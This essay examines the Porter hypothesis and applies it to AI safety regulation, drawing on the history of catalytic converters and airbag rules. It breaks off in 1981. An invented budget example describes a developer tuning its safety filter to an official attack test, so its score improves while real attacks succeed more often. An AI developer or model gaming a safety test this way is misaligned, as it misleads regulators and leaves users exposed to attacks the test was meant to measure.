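# The Porter hypothesis and AI safety requirements: does regulation induce safety innovation?

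## The Porter hypothesis and the question for AI

The Porter hypothesis is the claim that strict, well-designed regulation can trigger innovation that offsets part or all of the cost of complying. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed it in 1991 for environmental rules, and economists have debated it ever since. Lawmakers now face a related question about artificial intelligence. If the law makes AI developers test their models, secure them against theft or accept liability for harm the models cause, does it produce better safety technology or more paperwork? AI rules are too new to settle the matter by themselves, but older rules, especially those for cars and power plants, have had decades to show results.

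The Porter hypothesis rests on a more general idea, induced innovation. The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention". *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) treats this passage as probably the first discussion of the subject. When labour becomes more expensive, for example, inventors look for ways to use less of it. A pollution rule has a similar effect on factories' use of clean air, which had previously been free.

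### Porter's argument

Porter first set out his view in *America's Green Strategy* (1991), a short essay for Scientific American. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) quotes the essay's central claim, that strict environmental rules "often enhance" a firm's advantage over its rivals. Many economists objected, and Porter replied at length with Claas van der Linde in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They blamed the disagreement on a static picture of the firm, in which every company has already found the cheapest way to make its products and any new constraint must raise its costs. They argued that real companies have poor information and limited attention, and that their managers do not always want what the owners want.

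They listed six things that regulation can do in such a world. A rule can draw managers' attention to waste and overlooked improvements. It can also make a firm collect information. An American law of 1986 required more than 20,000 factories to report their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals, and Porter and van der Linde held that such reporting often leads to cleaner production even where the law requires no reductions. A rule also makes it more certain that investment in cleaner methods will be worthwhile. It puts pressure on an organisation that would otherwise be slow to change, much as a strong competitor or a demanding customer does. During the transition to cleaner methods, it stops rivals from gaining an advantage by not investing.

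The sixth item, which may matter more for AI than the other five, is a reason to regulate even when the hypothesis fails. Porter and van der Linde conceded that innovation will not always cover the cost of complying, and that where it falls short, only regulation will reduce the pollution. Ambec and colleagues reasonably leave this item out of their list of reasons why rules might lead to innovation.

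Stringency is how far a rule requires firms to go beyond what they would do without it. Under the Porter hypothesis, a stricter rule has a higher gross cost, but the savings it leads to may rise faster than that cost. A firm can meet a lax rule by fitting a filter to the end of the pipe, which costs money and improves nothing else, whereas a strict rule may force it to redesign the product or the process, and the savings come from that redesign. The Environmental Law Institute's *Innovation, Cost and Environmental Regulation* (1999) draws the corollary that small changes in a standard will not get a firm to re-examine how it works.

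Porter and van der Linde called the savings innovation offsets. A product offset is an improvement in what the firm sells. The electronics company Raytheon, for example, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this impossible, then found a reusable cleaning agent that raised average quality and lowered operating costs. A process offset is an improvement in how the firm makes the product. When Dow Chemical had to close some wastewater ponds, it spent $250,000 redesigning a process and saved $2.4 million a year.

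### The Robbins Company

One of their cases, the Robbins Company of Attleboro, Massachusetts, has unusually full figures. The company made jewellery and awards, and its plating lines used 500,000 gallons of water a week. According to a case file from the International Cleaner Production Information Clearinghouse, it let the waste settle in a large holding tank before releasing the water into a nearby river. The tank could not meet new regulations, and the company regularly violated its discharge permit and faced closure.

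A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000 and met only the rules then in force. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a closed-loop system that purified the used water and returned it to the plating line. Water use fell to 500 gallons a week. The recycled water was 40 times cleaner than city water, so the plating improved and the company rejected fewer pieces. The system saved over $115,000 a year in water, chemicals, disposal and laboratory fees.

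Robbins saved $280,000 at the outset compared with the conventional plant, but this shows only that one way of complying was cheaper than another. Porter's bolder claim needs a comparison with the old holding tank, which represents a world where nobody enforced a rule. By that comparison, the company spent $220,000, recovered it in about 23 months, and was about $355,000 ahead after five years, before interest. A profile of the firm, *Environmental Accounting Snapshot*, puts the yearly saving over the original system at $117,000. It counts the avoided fines separately, which is right because there would be no fines to avoid without the rule. It also reports that many of the benefits were unexpected. EHS Today's *TharpeRobbins Environmental Responsibility* describes the loop still running after twenty years, on 650 gallons a week.

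### The ten-dollar bill on the pavement

If the investment was that good, it is odd that Robbins waited for the threat of closure. Economists compare such an opportunity to a $10 bill on the ground, which someone would already have picked up. A firm that wants profit should not need a regulator to point out an investment that pays for itself in two years.

In the same issue of the journal, Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), three economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, argued in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that offsets are special cases and tiny compared with the costs. According to the Wilson Quarterly's summary of both papers, *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the United States spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, while the estimated offsets came to less than $2 billion. The economists added that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms, it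 would be hard not to find a few that had gained. They also cited officials at Dow and three other companies on Porter and van der Linde's own list, all of whom called environmental protection a significant net cost.

The $2 billion estimate may well be too low. Porter and van der Linde complained that studies of compliance costs assume firms won't innovate, and the savings from a redesigned production line are hard to trace to any one rule. Still, the true savings would have to be more than fifty times the estimate to cover the cost of compliance. Plant-level research that the Environmental Law Institute reviewed a few years later found savings of about 18 cents for each dollar spent, a larger share than the $2 billion estimate implies.

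The case studies do not establish the general claim either. Porter and van der Linde cite a survey of 29 chemical plants in which only one of 181 waste-reduction projects raised net costs, but the plants had chosen to carry out these projects. In The Environmental Forum's *The Porter Hypothesis* (1999), the economist Richard Morgenstern compared the method to "looking at the winners in a race".

*Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*, an early critique from Resources for the Future, argued that if a firm cannot spot a saving on its own production line, a government agency is even less likely to. Searching costs money, so a sensible firm stops when the next search is likely to cost more than it saves, even if that means missing some savings that look obvious in hindsight.

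### Why firms might miss savings

Ambec and colleagues set out several replies. One group of theories drops the assumption that managers maximise profit. A manager may dislike risk, or may keep putting off a project that costs money now and brings benefits later. A manager may also know more than the owners about what a new technology would cost, and exaggerate the figure to get a bigger budget or an easier life. If a rule makes the investment compulsory, managers can no longer avoid it for these reasons, and the owners can end up richer.

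Some evidence suggests that firms overlook profitable savings. Porter and van der Linde point to an American government programme that advised companies on efficient lighting. Nearly 80 percent of the reported projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how Linda Greer, an environmental campaigner, helped a Dow plant cut toxic emissions by 37 percent and save $5.6 million a year. Her organisation then approached 65 other firms, and none accepted. But both schemes were voluntary, and advice was enough for the firms that took part, so they support Porter's view that firms miss savings better than they support his case for regulation.

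Other theories keep the assumption that managers seek profit and attribute the problem to market failures. One such failure is knowledge spillover. If rivals can copy a new method cheaply, the firm that pays for the research captures only part of the return, so every firm does too little research. A rule that forces all of them to adopt better methods can leave all of them better off. Another failure is that buyers often cannot tell a clean product from a dirty one. They will then not pay extra for the clean one, and fierce competition drives it off the market. A label or a minimum standard can bring it back.

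These two explanations answer the objection in the joke about the $10 bill, because no single firm could have captured the gain alone. They also fit AI safety fairly well. Once a developer publishes a technique for making a model refuse dangerous requests, its competitors can use it, and a customer choosing between two chatbots can't easily tell which is better defended. However, spillovers are an argument for subsidising research as well as for regulation, and Resources for the Future thought they might justify subsidies.

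### Three versions of the hypothesis

People disagreed partly because they were attacking and defending different claims. Jaffe and Palmer distinguished three of these claims in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), and later writers have kept the names they chose.

The weak version of the hypothesis is that regulation spurs some innovation, because a firm under a new constraint will look for cheaper ways to meet it. If the firm was already maximising profit, the constraint cannot raise its profit, so the innovation must cost the firm more than it gains. This comparison leaves out the value of cleaner air to everyone else. The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a goal and leave the means open, spur more innovation than prescriptive ones. The strong version, which started the dispute, is that the innovation more than repays the cost of the rule.

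A little notation shows how far apart the claims are. Let *C* be what a rule would cost firms if they complied with existing methods, *S* what they get back through innovation after paying for the research, and *B* the benefit to the rest of society. The strong version requires

*S* > *C*.

The rule is worth having whenever

*B* > *C* − *S*.

In 1992, *C* was $102 billion and *S* was below $2 billion, so the strong version fails badly. The rules were still worthwhile if the cleaner environment was worth more than the difference, a little over $100 billion a year. Palmer and colleagues wanted regulators to apply this test.

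### Three kinds of rule

The narrow version depends on how legislators write the rule. A performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the firm. A technology standard specifies the equipment or method, either explicitly or in effect. A process requirement mandates a procedure, such as testing, documenting or reporting, without setting the result. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) on climate change distinguishes the first two in the same way, separating standards that mandate an environmental outcome per unit of product from those that mandate a specific technology or production method.

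For AI, a performance standard might require that no more than one in a hundred expert attempts to get bomb-making instructions out of a model succeed. A technology standard might require a particular filter on the model's output. A process requirement might oblige the developer to test for the danger before release and report the results, whatever they are.

Porter and van der Linde strongly preferred performance standards, which set the outcome and let firms choose how to reach it, to rules that prescribe a technology. Treating one technology as the "best" in law, they wrote, almost guarantees that nobody will develop a better one. The Mercatus Center, a market-minded research centre in Virginia, agrees, arguing that firms know their own operations better than regulators do and that a prescribed design often discourages or even outlaws alternatives. But Porter and van der Linde admitted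 that a firm has no reason to go further once it meets a performance standard, so they liked pollution taxes and tradable permits even more.

In practice, a performance standard can work much like a technology standard. Jaffe and Palmer observe that American environmental rules rarely ordered firms to install a given device, but regulators often derived the emission limit from what one device could achieve, and a firm that installed that device got its permit more easily. The same could happen in AI if an agency bases a limit on what one company's filter achieves.

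### What AI safety policy needs

A safety rule can be worth having even if it never pays for itself, just as fire doors are worth requiring in hotels whether or not they raise profits. If a rule for AI prevents enough harm, *B* exceeds the net cost and the rule is justified, regardless of *S*. Policy for AI therefore needs mainly the weak and narrow versions of the hypothesis. The weak version matters because better methods make a given level of safety cheaper and higher levels achievable. The narrow version matters because legislators can use it to decide how to write the rule. The strong version would help mainly by giving companies less reason to fight the law.

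This version is also the least likely to carry over to AI. Porter and van der Linde expected offsets to be common because pollution is waste, like solvent that a factory has paid for and then loses up the chimney. A chatbot's dangerous answer does not waste a raw material in this way. Some safety work also improves the product, since a model that reliably follows its instructions is both safer and easier to sell, but a defence against would-be bomb-makers does little for ordinary customers. Porter and van der Linde put to one side a plainer kind of innovation, which only makes clean-up cheaper. That kind does carry over, and its equivalent in AI safety, a cheaper or better defence, is most of what one wants.

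Jaffe and Palmer report two cautions from earlier writers that apply even to the weak version. Research on compliance may displace more valuable research, which in an AI company could include safety research. A firm may also hold back a better method if it expects the regulator to respond by tightening the standard.

### Safety innovation and compliance spending

Safety innovation is a new method that makes a higher level of safety attainable, or a given level cheaper. Compliance spending is the money and effort that go into meeting a rule or proving that it is met, whether or not anything new results. Research that a firm does in order to comply is compliance spending, but it leads to safety innovation only if it produces such a method. Jaffe and Palmer found a gap between spending and results in their own data, where industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose but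 showed little sign of extra patents.

The table illustrates the difference with an invented budget, in millions of dollars. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, becomes subject to the one-in-a-hundred standard above and must also test and report every year. It spends $10 million in the first year. The other columns show three possible second years.

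| | Year 1 | Year 2: nothing new | Year 2: better filter | Year 2: filter tuned to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reports and legal work | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staff who check flagged conversations | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Research on filters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **8.5** | **8.5** |
| Attacks that succeed in the official test | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
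| Attacks that succeed in real use | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

If the research fails, the company spends another $10 million and gets no safety innovation. The money may still be well spent, because more attacks might succeed without it. If the research produces a better filter, the company needs fewer people to check conversations, and four-fifths of the attacks that used to work now fail. The weak version of the hypothesis holds in this second case, but the strong version does not, because the rule still costs $8.5 million a year and the company would be richer without it.

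In the last column, the engineers have trained the filter on the kinds of attack in the official test. This is test gaming, which improves the measured result but not the outcome it stands for. The company has cut its checking staff because of the score, so real attackers now do better than in the first year. A regulator who sees only the accounts and the test result cannot tell this company from the one with the better filter.

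## Catalytic converters and the 1970 Clean Air Act

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, the United States Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90 percent within five or six years, although nobody yet knew how to build such a car for the mass market. A law like this is called technology-forcing because it demands more than existing technology can deliver. The Act was also a performance standard, with limits set in grams per mile. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls it probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history. Carmakers met most of its limits years late, using the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns harmful gases into harmless ones. This history supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis well, and somewhat better than the statistics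 do.

### Before the Act

The idea of cleaning car exhaust with a catalyst predated the Act. Eugene Houdry, an engineer whose refining process had made petrol much easier to produce, built a rudimentary converter in the 1950s after he realised that cars were filling Los Angeles with smog. The law professor Ann Carlson tells his story in *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), published on the environmental website Resilience.

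This early type, the oxidation catalyst, typically has a ceramic core with a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal. As hot exhaust flows over the metal, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The metal speeds up the reaction without being consumed. But petrol at the time contained lead, which settles on the metal and keeps the exhaust from reaching it.

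Carmakers also knew about catalysts by 1957, when their joint research group reported that oxidation catalysts were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust, but warned readers not to expect them on cars soon. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, lists the problems the group gave: noise, heat, size, slow warm-up and lead.

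California then used outside inventors to put pressure on reluctant carmakers. A 1963 law let the state require exhaust controls within a year of certifying that practical, reasonably priced ones existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit such controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from teams of independent suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could equip the 1966 models after all, with their own catalyst-free systems.

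Some carmakers had been preparing for 1966 all along. A Justice Department memorandum quotes an internal company paper whose author recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture" while the company got ready for 1966. The memorandum appears in a volume of hearings by the Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The government accused the carmakers of agreeing not to compete over pollution control. General Motors, for example, described a working system to an engineers' meeting in 1962 but did not install it until the whole industry moved together.

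This was the prosecutors' account, and the companies settled in 1969, so no trial tested it. But the memorandum also contains an explanation that doesn't depend on a conspiracy. A technical manager at the chemical company Du Pont wrote in 1962 that no carmaker could justify much research, because a rival might find a solution that worked less well but cost the motorist less. He thought the only incentive was to "just barely solve the problem at the minimum cost". A buyer gains almost nothing from making his own car's exhaust cleaner, so a company that was alone in paying for cleaner exhaust would put itself at a disadvantage. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage.

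### The limits and the delays

The Act required new cars to emit no more than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile by the 1975 model year, and no more than 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile by the 1976 model year. Each car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. Congress chose these limits to protect health and did not base them on cost. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

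The table shows how long it took for the limits to take effect. The figures for the limits in force come from *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a report for California's air regulator.

| Federal limits, grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force for 1970 models | 4.1 | 34 | none |
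| **Demanded by the Act for 1975–76** | **0.41** | **3.4** | **0.4** |
| In force for 1975–76 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| In force for 1977–79 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| In force for 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| In force for 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforced the limits, granted a one-year delay in 1973. Congress moved the deadline again in 1974, and the agency added another year in 1975 because it feared that catalysts would emit dangerous sulphates, which never happened. In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0. Even then, about a third of petrol cars in 1981 and 1982 had waivers for carbon monoxide. The original nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 took effect federally with the 1994 models, 18 years late.

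Carmakers could not count on a delay. The Environmental Protection Agency could suspend the limits only for one year at a time and under strict conditions, and anything longer needed a vote in Congress. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) argue that the way an agency implements such a rule strongly affects the technology that follows. They contrast the Clean Air Act with the airbag rule, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could postpone by itself.

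### How the agency judged what was possible

Before ruling on a delay, the agency had to find out what the carmakers could build. The antitrust settlement made this harder. It was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, and it barred the companies from sharing research on emission controls. That restored some rivalry, but Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the result as an information vacuum in which nobody knew how far the technology had come. The agency gathered the missing information through public hearings and its own technical assessments.

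In the spring of 1972, after three weeks of hearings, the EPA's first head, William Ruckelshaus, refused to delay the 1975 emissions limits. No car had yet stayed within them for 50,000 miles, but he thought the manufacturers had time to meet them. Four of them sued. In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to him, holding that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. It also told him to show that his prediction method was reliable.

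For the second round, the agency ordered companies to hand over documents, and its staff worked through the test results for each family of engines. They looked for the best system each company had built and corrected the results where a test car had used outdated parts or the wrong fuel. They then simulated the official tests, in a quarter of a million calculations, to allow for variation between cars and between tests. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that General Motors could meet the 1975 limits on at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford on 55 percent, American Motors on 26 percent and Chrysler on none. The industry average of 66 percent was too low to supply the country with cars.

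The staff also checked carmakers' reports that catalysts failed in large numbers, at rates of up to 40 percent according to Chrysler. They found that many of the reported failures were cracks or melted patches that had little effect on performance. They compared five damaged catalysts from Ford with fourteen intact ones and found no significant difference. One badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70 percent of the hydrocarbons and 90 percent of the carbon monoxide.

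Chrysler was spending between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. Ruckelshaus said this troubled him, though he noted that American Motors, another small company, spent about as little relative to its market share.

Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, two of the firms that made catalysts and their parts, warned that a sudden nationwide launch could cause problems on the assembly line. Ruckelshaus took this warning more seriously than he would have from a carmaker, because the catalyst firms would profit from an early deadline. According to the decision printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works volume, he therefore delayed the national limits by a year but set stricter ones for California, about a tenth of the market, where every manufacturer would have to use catalysts. This would let the companies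 learn to mass-produce the device for California first.

A regulator setting a limit for AI safeguards would start from a similar position, since developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. The EPA could overcome that disadvantage because it had the power to demand data, and because every company had to run a standard driving test that measured emissions in grams. It also had witnesses who understood the technology and did not share the carmakers' interest in delay.

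### The 1975 cars

Ruckelshaus expected most models outside California to meet the interim limits without catalysts, but General Motors put them on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75 percent, Ford on 70 percent and American Motors on about a third. They did so mainly to save fuel. Carmakers had met earlier limits by retarding the spark and changing the mixture of air and fuel, which wasted petrol. With a catalyst to clean up the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again. General Motors told Congress that the fuel saved would offset the catalyst's price of about $150.

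This fuel saving, like the $280,000 that the Robbins Company saved at the outset, is relative to another way of complying. It does not show that the catalyst saved fuel compared with a car that had no emission controls, so it may not be an innovation offset.

The converter also doesn't fit well with Porter's view that lax rules lead to end-of-pipe filters and strict ones to redesign. Carmakers met the mild limits of the 1960s by adjusting the engine, and attached a device to the exhaust only when a strict limit forced them to. The redesign came later, when they had to deal with nitrogen oxides.

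The catalyst also changed the fuel supply. To protect it, the agency ordered that unleaded petrol be on sale across the country in time for the 1975 models. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, dates the start of the American lead phasedown to these rules. According to Carlson's article for Resilience, the air in Los Angeles contained 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does now. Much of the health benefit from this drop in lead was therefore a by-product of the rule.

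### The three-way catalyst

An oxidation catalyst makes carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons harmless by adding oxygen to them, but it doesn't treat nitrogen oxides, which have to lose oxygen to become harmless. A three-way catalyst, which contains rhodium as well as platinum, treats all three pollutants at once by moving oxygen from the nitrogen oxides to the other two. What comes out is mostly nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water.

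The exchange works well only if the engine takes in about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air, the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with spare oxygen in the exhaust instead of taking it from the nitrogen oxides. With more fuel, there is too little oxygen to convert all the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. An ordinary carburettor could not hold the mixture steady enough, so engineers placed an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connected it to a small computer, which adjusted the fuel supply through electronic fuel injection or a specially built carburettor. Like the older type, the three-way catalyst needed unleaded petrol.

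Universal Oil Products, a catalyst developer, proposed a three-way converter in 1973. Early in 1975 a vice-president of General Motors still called it "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California's air regulator published results for Volvos fitted with three-way converters. With an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear, the cars emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, all within the limits Congress had set in 1970. They also used less fuel than ordinary Volvos of that year, because they no longer needed the adjustments that had lowered both nitrogen oxides and efficiency.

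Volvo and its Swedish rival Saab had a commercial reason to go first. Rising wages and a strong currency were hurting their American sales, so they hoped to compete on technology instead. Dexter thinks it quite possible that, without foreign companies in the market, nobody would have shown that the system was practical, and the limits would have been weakened as a result.

Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides the following year anyway. Critics had pointed out that the system was unproven on six- and eight-cylinder engines, that the sensor lasted only 15,000 miles and that the catalyst used a lot of scarce rhodium. These objections were fair in 1977, but by the 1980 model year carmakers were selling three-way systems on larger engines too. A technology-forcing rule depends on a guess about what engineers will achieve, and Congress's second guess was too low.

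### The role of suppliers

Firms outside the car industry did much of the inventing. Engelhard, a precious metals company, developed the catalyst in Volvo's system, while the German company Bosch supplied the oxygen sensor and the fuel injection. Corning, a glass company, worked on the ceramic core. The Holley division of Colt Industries developed the electronically controlled carburettor that Ford used in 1978. Dexter gives the catalyst makers the leading part, although General Motors and Ford also spent heavily on converters. One observer put General Motors' investment at about $215 million by 1975.

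Their incentives explain much of this. The limit was an expense for carmakers, and success in the laboratory would only make it harder for them to ask for a delay. Catalyst makers, however, gained a market of ten million cars a year. In 1972 Engelhard announced that one of its converters had met the 1975 limits for 50,000 miles. Ford, an Engelhard customer, disputed the test because Engelhard had used specially purified petrol and had not followed the official driving cycle. An Engelhard representative later testified that Chrysler had turned to another supplier partly because of Engelhard's outspoken evidence to the agency. Chrysler denied this.

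In *Forcing technological change*, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) used patents, interviews and engineers' conference papers to trace who was responsible for new developments. They found that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took over as the technology matured. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a supplier like Engelhard would be an independent company that sells safeguards to developers, and it too would depend on regulation for much of its market.

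### What the patents show

The fullest statistical evidence comes from Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. They searched American patent records by keyword and technical class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant patents, since a catalyst for a power station can fall into the same class as one for a car. This left 2,108 emission-control patents that companies had applied for between 1968 and 1998. The researchers dated each patent by its application rather than its grant, because the application is closer to the time of the invention.

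Patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. This pattern fits the law, because Congress imposed strict limits in 1970 and 1990 and the agency added little in between. The timing within each decade also fits. The researchers controlled for other influences and found that patenting peaked in 1976 or 1977, three to five years before the limits of 1980 and 1981, and again in 1992 or 1993, one or two years before those of 1994.

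However, patenting had no significant relationship with the cost of compliance. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

log(expected patents) = *a* + *bD* + *cP* + *y*,

where *D* is the logarithm of estimated spending on emission-control devices a year earlier, *P* is the number of patents on cars in general and *y* is a separate term for each year. If tougher rules raise costs and higher costs lead to more inventions, *b* should be positive. For emission control it was indistinguishable from zero, although the same method did find a link for car-safety equipment.

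Lee and colleagues reply that *b* is an average over three decades. About 30 percent of that period fell in the 1980s, when there was no new pressure to invent, which could hide a real effect in the 1970s and 1990s. They point instead to the yearly terms, which were high in the decades of strict regulation.

This argument is only half convincing. A weak link between device costs and patenting indeed does not refute the law's effect. Costs climbed steeply between 1980 and 1984, when carmakers installed technology invented years before, and then stayed high while patenting was low. Cost therefore reflects past inventions better than it reflects the pressure to make new ones. But the yearly terms cannot prove that the law had an effect either, because they capture everything that changed from year to year, including oil prices and the economy. Patents on car safety rose and fell in much the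 same way, and emission patents closely followed the general trend in car patents.

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) tried to solve the problem in a companion paper, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, by dividing 1970 to 1998 into seven periods and estimating the effect of cost in each. The effect was positive and significant only in 1970–73 and 1990–93, as their explanation predicts. But they assumed that the cost of the devices did not change between 1984 and 1994, so the 1990–93 result cannot reflect rising costs. It mostly reflects the large number of patents in those years. They made a similar assumption for 1970 to 1972, so the 1970–73 result is based on little variation in cost.

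The statistics therefore show that inventions clustered around strict rules, but not how many the rules caused. The history is stronger evidence of causation. Carmakers had known since 1957 that catalysts were promising, but they turned down the suppliers' versions in 1964. They put converters on most new cars only when limits came into force that were hard to meet without them.

The companion paper also tested Porter's idea that strict rules at home give domestic firms a lead. It compared six American firms, four of them suppliers, with foreign companies that patented in the United States. The American firms responded more strongly in the early 1970s, but the difference was only marginally significant after the researchers allowed for foreign patents, and it disappeared when they averaged costs over three years. They found no such lead in the 1990s. The published version, *Linking induced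 technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), therefore calls the American lead temporary. A lead in patents also doesn't show that the American firms earned higher profits.

The limits were performance standards, which let companies try different methods. Honda met the original 1975 limits with a new type of engine that needed no catalyst, and Chrysler worked on an engine that burned a very lean mixture. Lee and colleagues claim that this flexibility supports the narrow version of the hypothesis, but they had no prescriptive rule for comparison, so the claim goes too far.

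### What it cost

In 1990 the EPA estimated that cutting emissions by 90 percent from pre-1970 levels had added $746 to the cost of a car. The stricter limits of 1994 added about $97 more. For 1981 models, Chen and colleagues report estimates between $875 and $1,350 in 2002 dollars. They also found that, before the rules took effect, regulators tended to underestimate costs and carmakers tended to overestimate them by a larger margin. Costs fell slightly between 1981 and 1994 while the limits stayed the same, which suggests that companies were learning to meet them more cheaply.

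None of these studies shows that the savings repaid the cost, so the case does not support the strong version. The largest offset may have been unplanned. Johnson describes how engineers added sensors and computers to the engine to control emissions, then used them in the 1980s and 1990s to improve combustion in general. Nobody has reliably estimated the value of this offset, and doing so would be hard because cheap microprocessors would probably have reached cars eventually without the Clean Air Act.

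## Airbags and the passive restraint rule

While carmakers were fighting the emission limits, they faced a second technology-forcing rule, which they held off for almost two decades. It required passive restraints, devices that protect people in a crash without their having to do anything, and the officials who wrote it meant airbags. Lee and colleagues, whose patent study covers both rules, call the pair about as close to an ideal natural experiment as a historian could want. The same companies faced both rules from about 1970, and a new federal agency enforced each one. But the rules differed in who could postpone them, how difficult the technology was and how much buyers wanted it. Any of these differences might explain why the emission limits worked years earlier.

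### Standard 208

Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting people inside cars, began in 1967 as a requirement to install seat belts. Few people wore them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, observed more than 4,000 drivers and found that 16 percent wore lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9 percent in small cities, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005). Albaum sat on the institute's board for eighteen years and doesn't claim to be neutral, but he relies heavily on archives and sworn testimony.

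In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration turned Standard 208 into a performance standard. A carmaker had to crash a car into a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour, head-on or at an angle of up to 30 degrees, with a 5-foot-9-inch dummy inside. The dummy's injury readings had to stay below set limits, and the protection had to work without any action by the occupant.

An airbag uses a sensor to detect sudden deceleration, then inflates from the steering column or dashboard and quickly deflates to absorb the force. The agency later also accepted automatic seat belts, which are attached to the door and close around the occupant on their own.

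Officials kept changing the deadline. Justice White (1983) recounted in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* that they had issued about 60 notices imposing, changing or withdrawing the rule by the time it reached the Supreme Court. The table lists the main decisions.

| Decision | Who made it | When cars had to have passive restraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Safety agency | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all seats |
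| March 1971 | Safety agency | August 1973 for front seats, August 1975 for all seats |
| October 1971 | Safety agency, after White House pressure | August 1975 |
| 1975 | Safety agency | August 1976 |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman | No date |
| 1977 | Transportation Secretary Brock Adams | 1982 models for large cars, 1984 models for all |
| 1981 | Safety agency | Rule withdrawn |
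| 1984 | Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole | 10 percent of 1987 models, rising to all 1990 models |
| 1991 | Congress | Airbags in all cars built from September 1997 |

### The interlock and General Motors' airbag

In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca visited President Nixon, and Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to have the Transportation Secretary stop the airbag regulations. The Secretary objected in a handwritten letter, but Nixon did not change his mind.

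That October the agency postponed the requirement by two years. In the meantime, carmakers could install an ignition interlock, which Ford had been promoting. It kept the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. According to Albaum, the agency cited no research on whether the interlock would work, because none existed.

The interlock got more people to wear seat belts. In one survey, 44 percent of city drivers whose cars had it wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8 percent in cars with only a buzzer and a warning light. But motorists hated it, and many had it disconnected. Congress outlawed the requirement in October 1974, about a year after the first interlock cars went on sale, and gave itself a veto over any future rule that required more than seat belts.

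General Motors took the airbag further than any other carmaker. It built 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags for the 1973 model year and planned 100,000 airbag cars for 1974 and a million for 1975. It then cut those plans to 50,000 and 100,000, partly because the safety agency had been late in settling the crash test. In December 1972 a federal court had ruled that the agency could demand technology that did not exist yet, but had rejected its test dummy. The dummy's neck was not flexible enough and the agency had not specified how to build the head, so tests were not repeatable. The crash test was less settled than the driving test for emissions, and the agency had to adopt a new dummy, which General Motors had helped to develop.

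General Motors sold airbags as an option for $225 to $315 from 1974 to 1976. It sold only about 10,000 cars with them, then dropped the option. It had hoped to sell 300,000 or more, according to *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004).

### Withdrawal and return

In 1976 Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible, but he suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist them. Adams restored it within months of taking office. The agency expected carmakers to install airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached.

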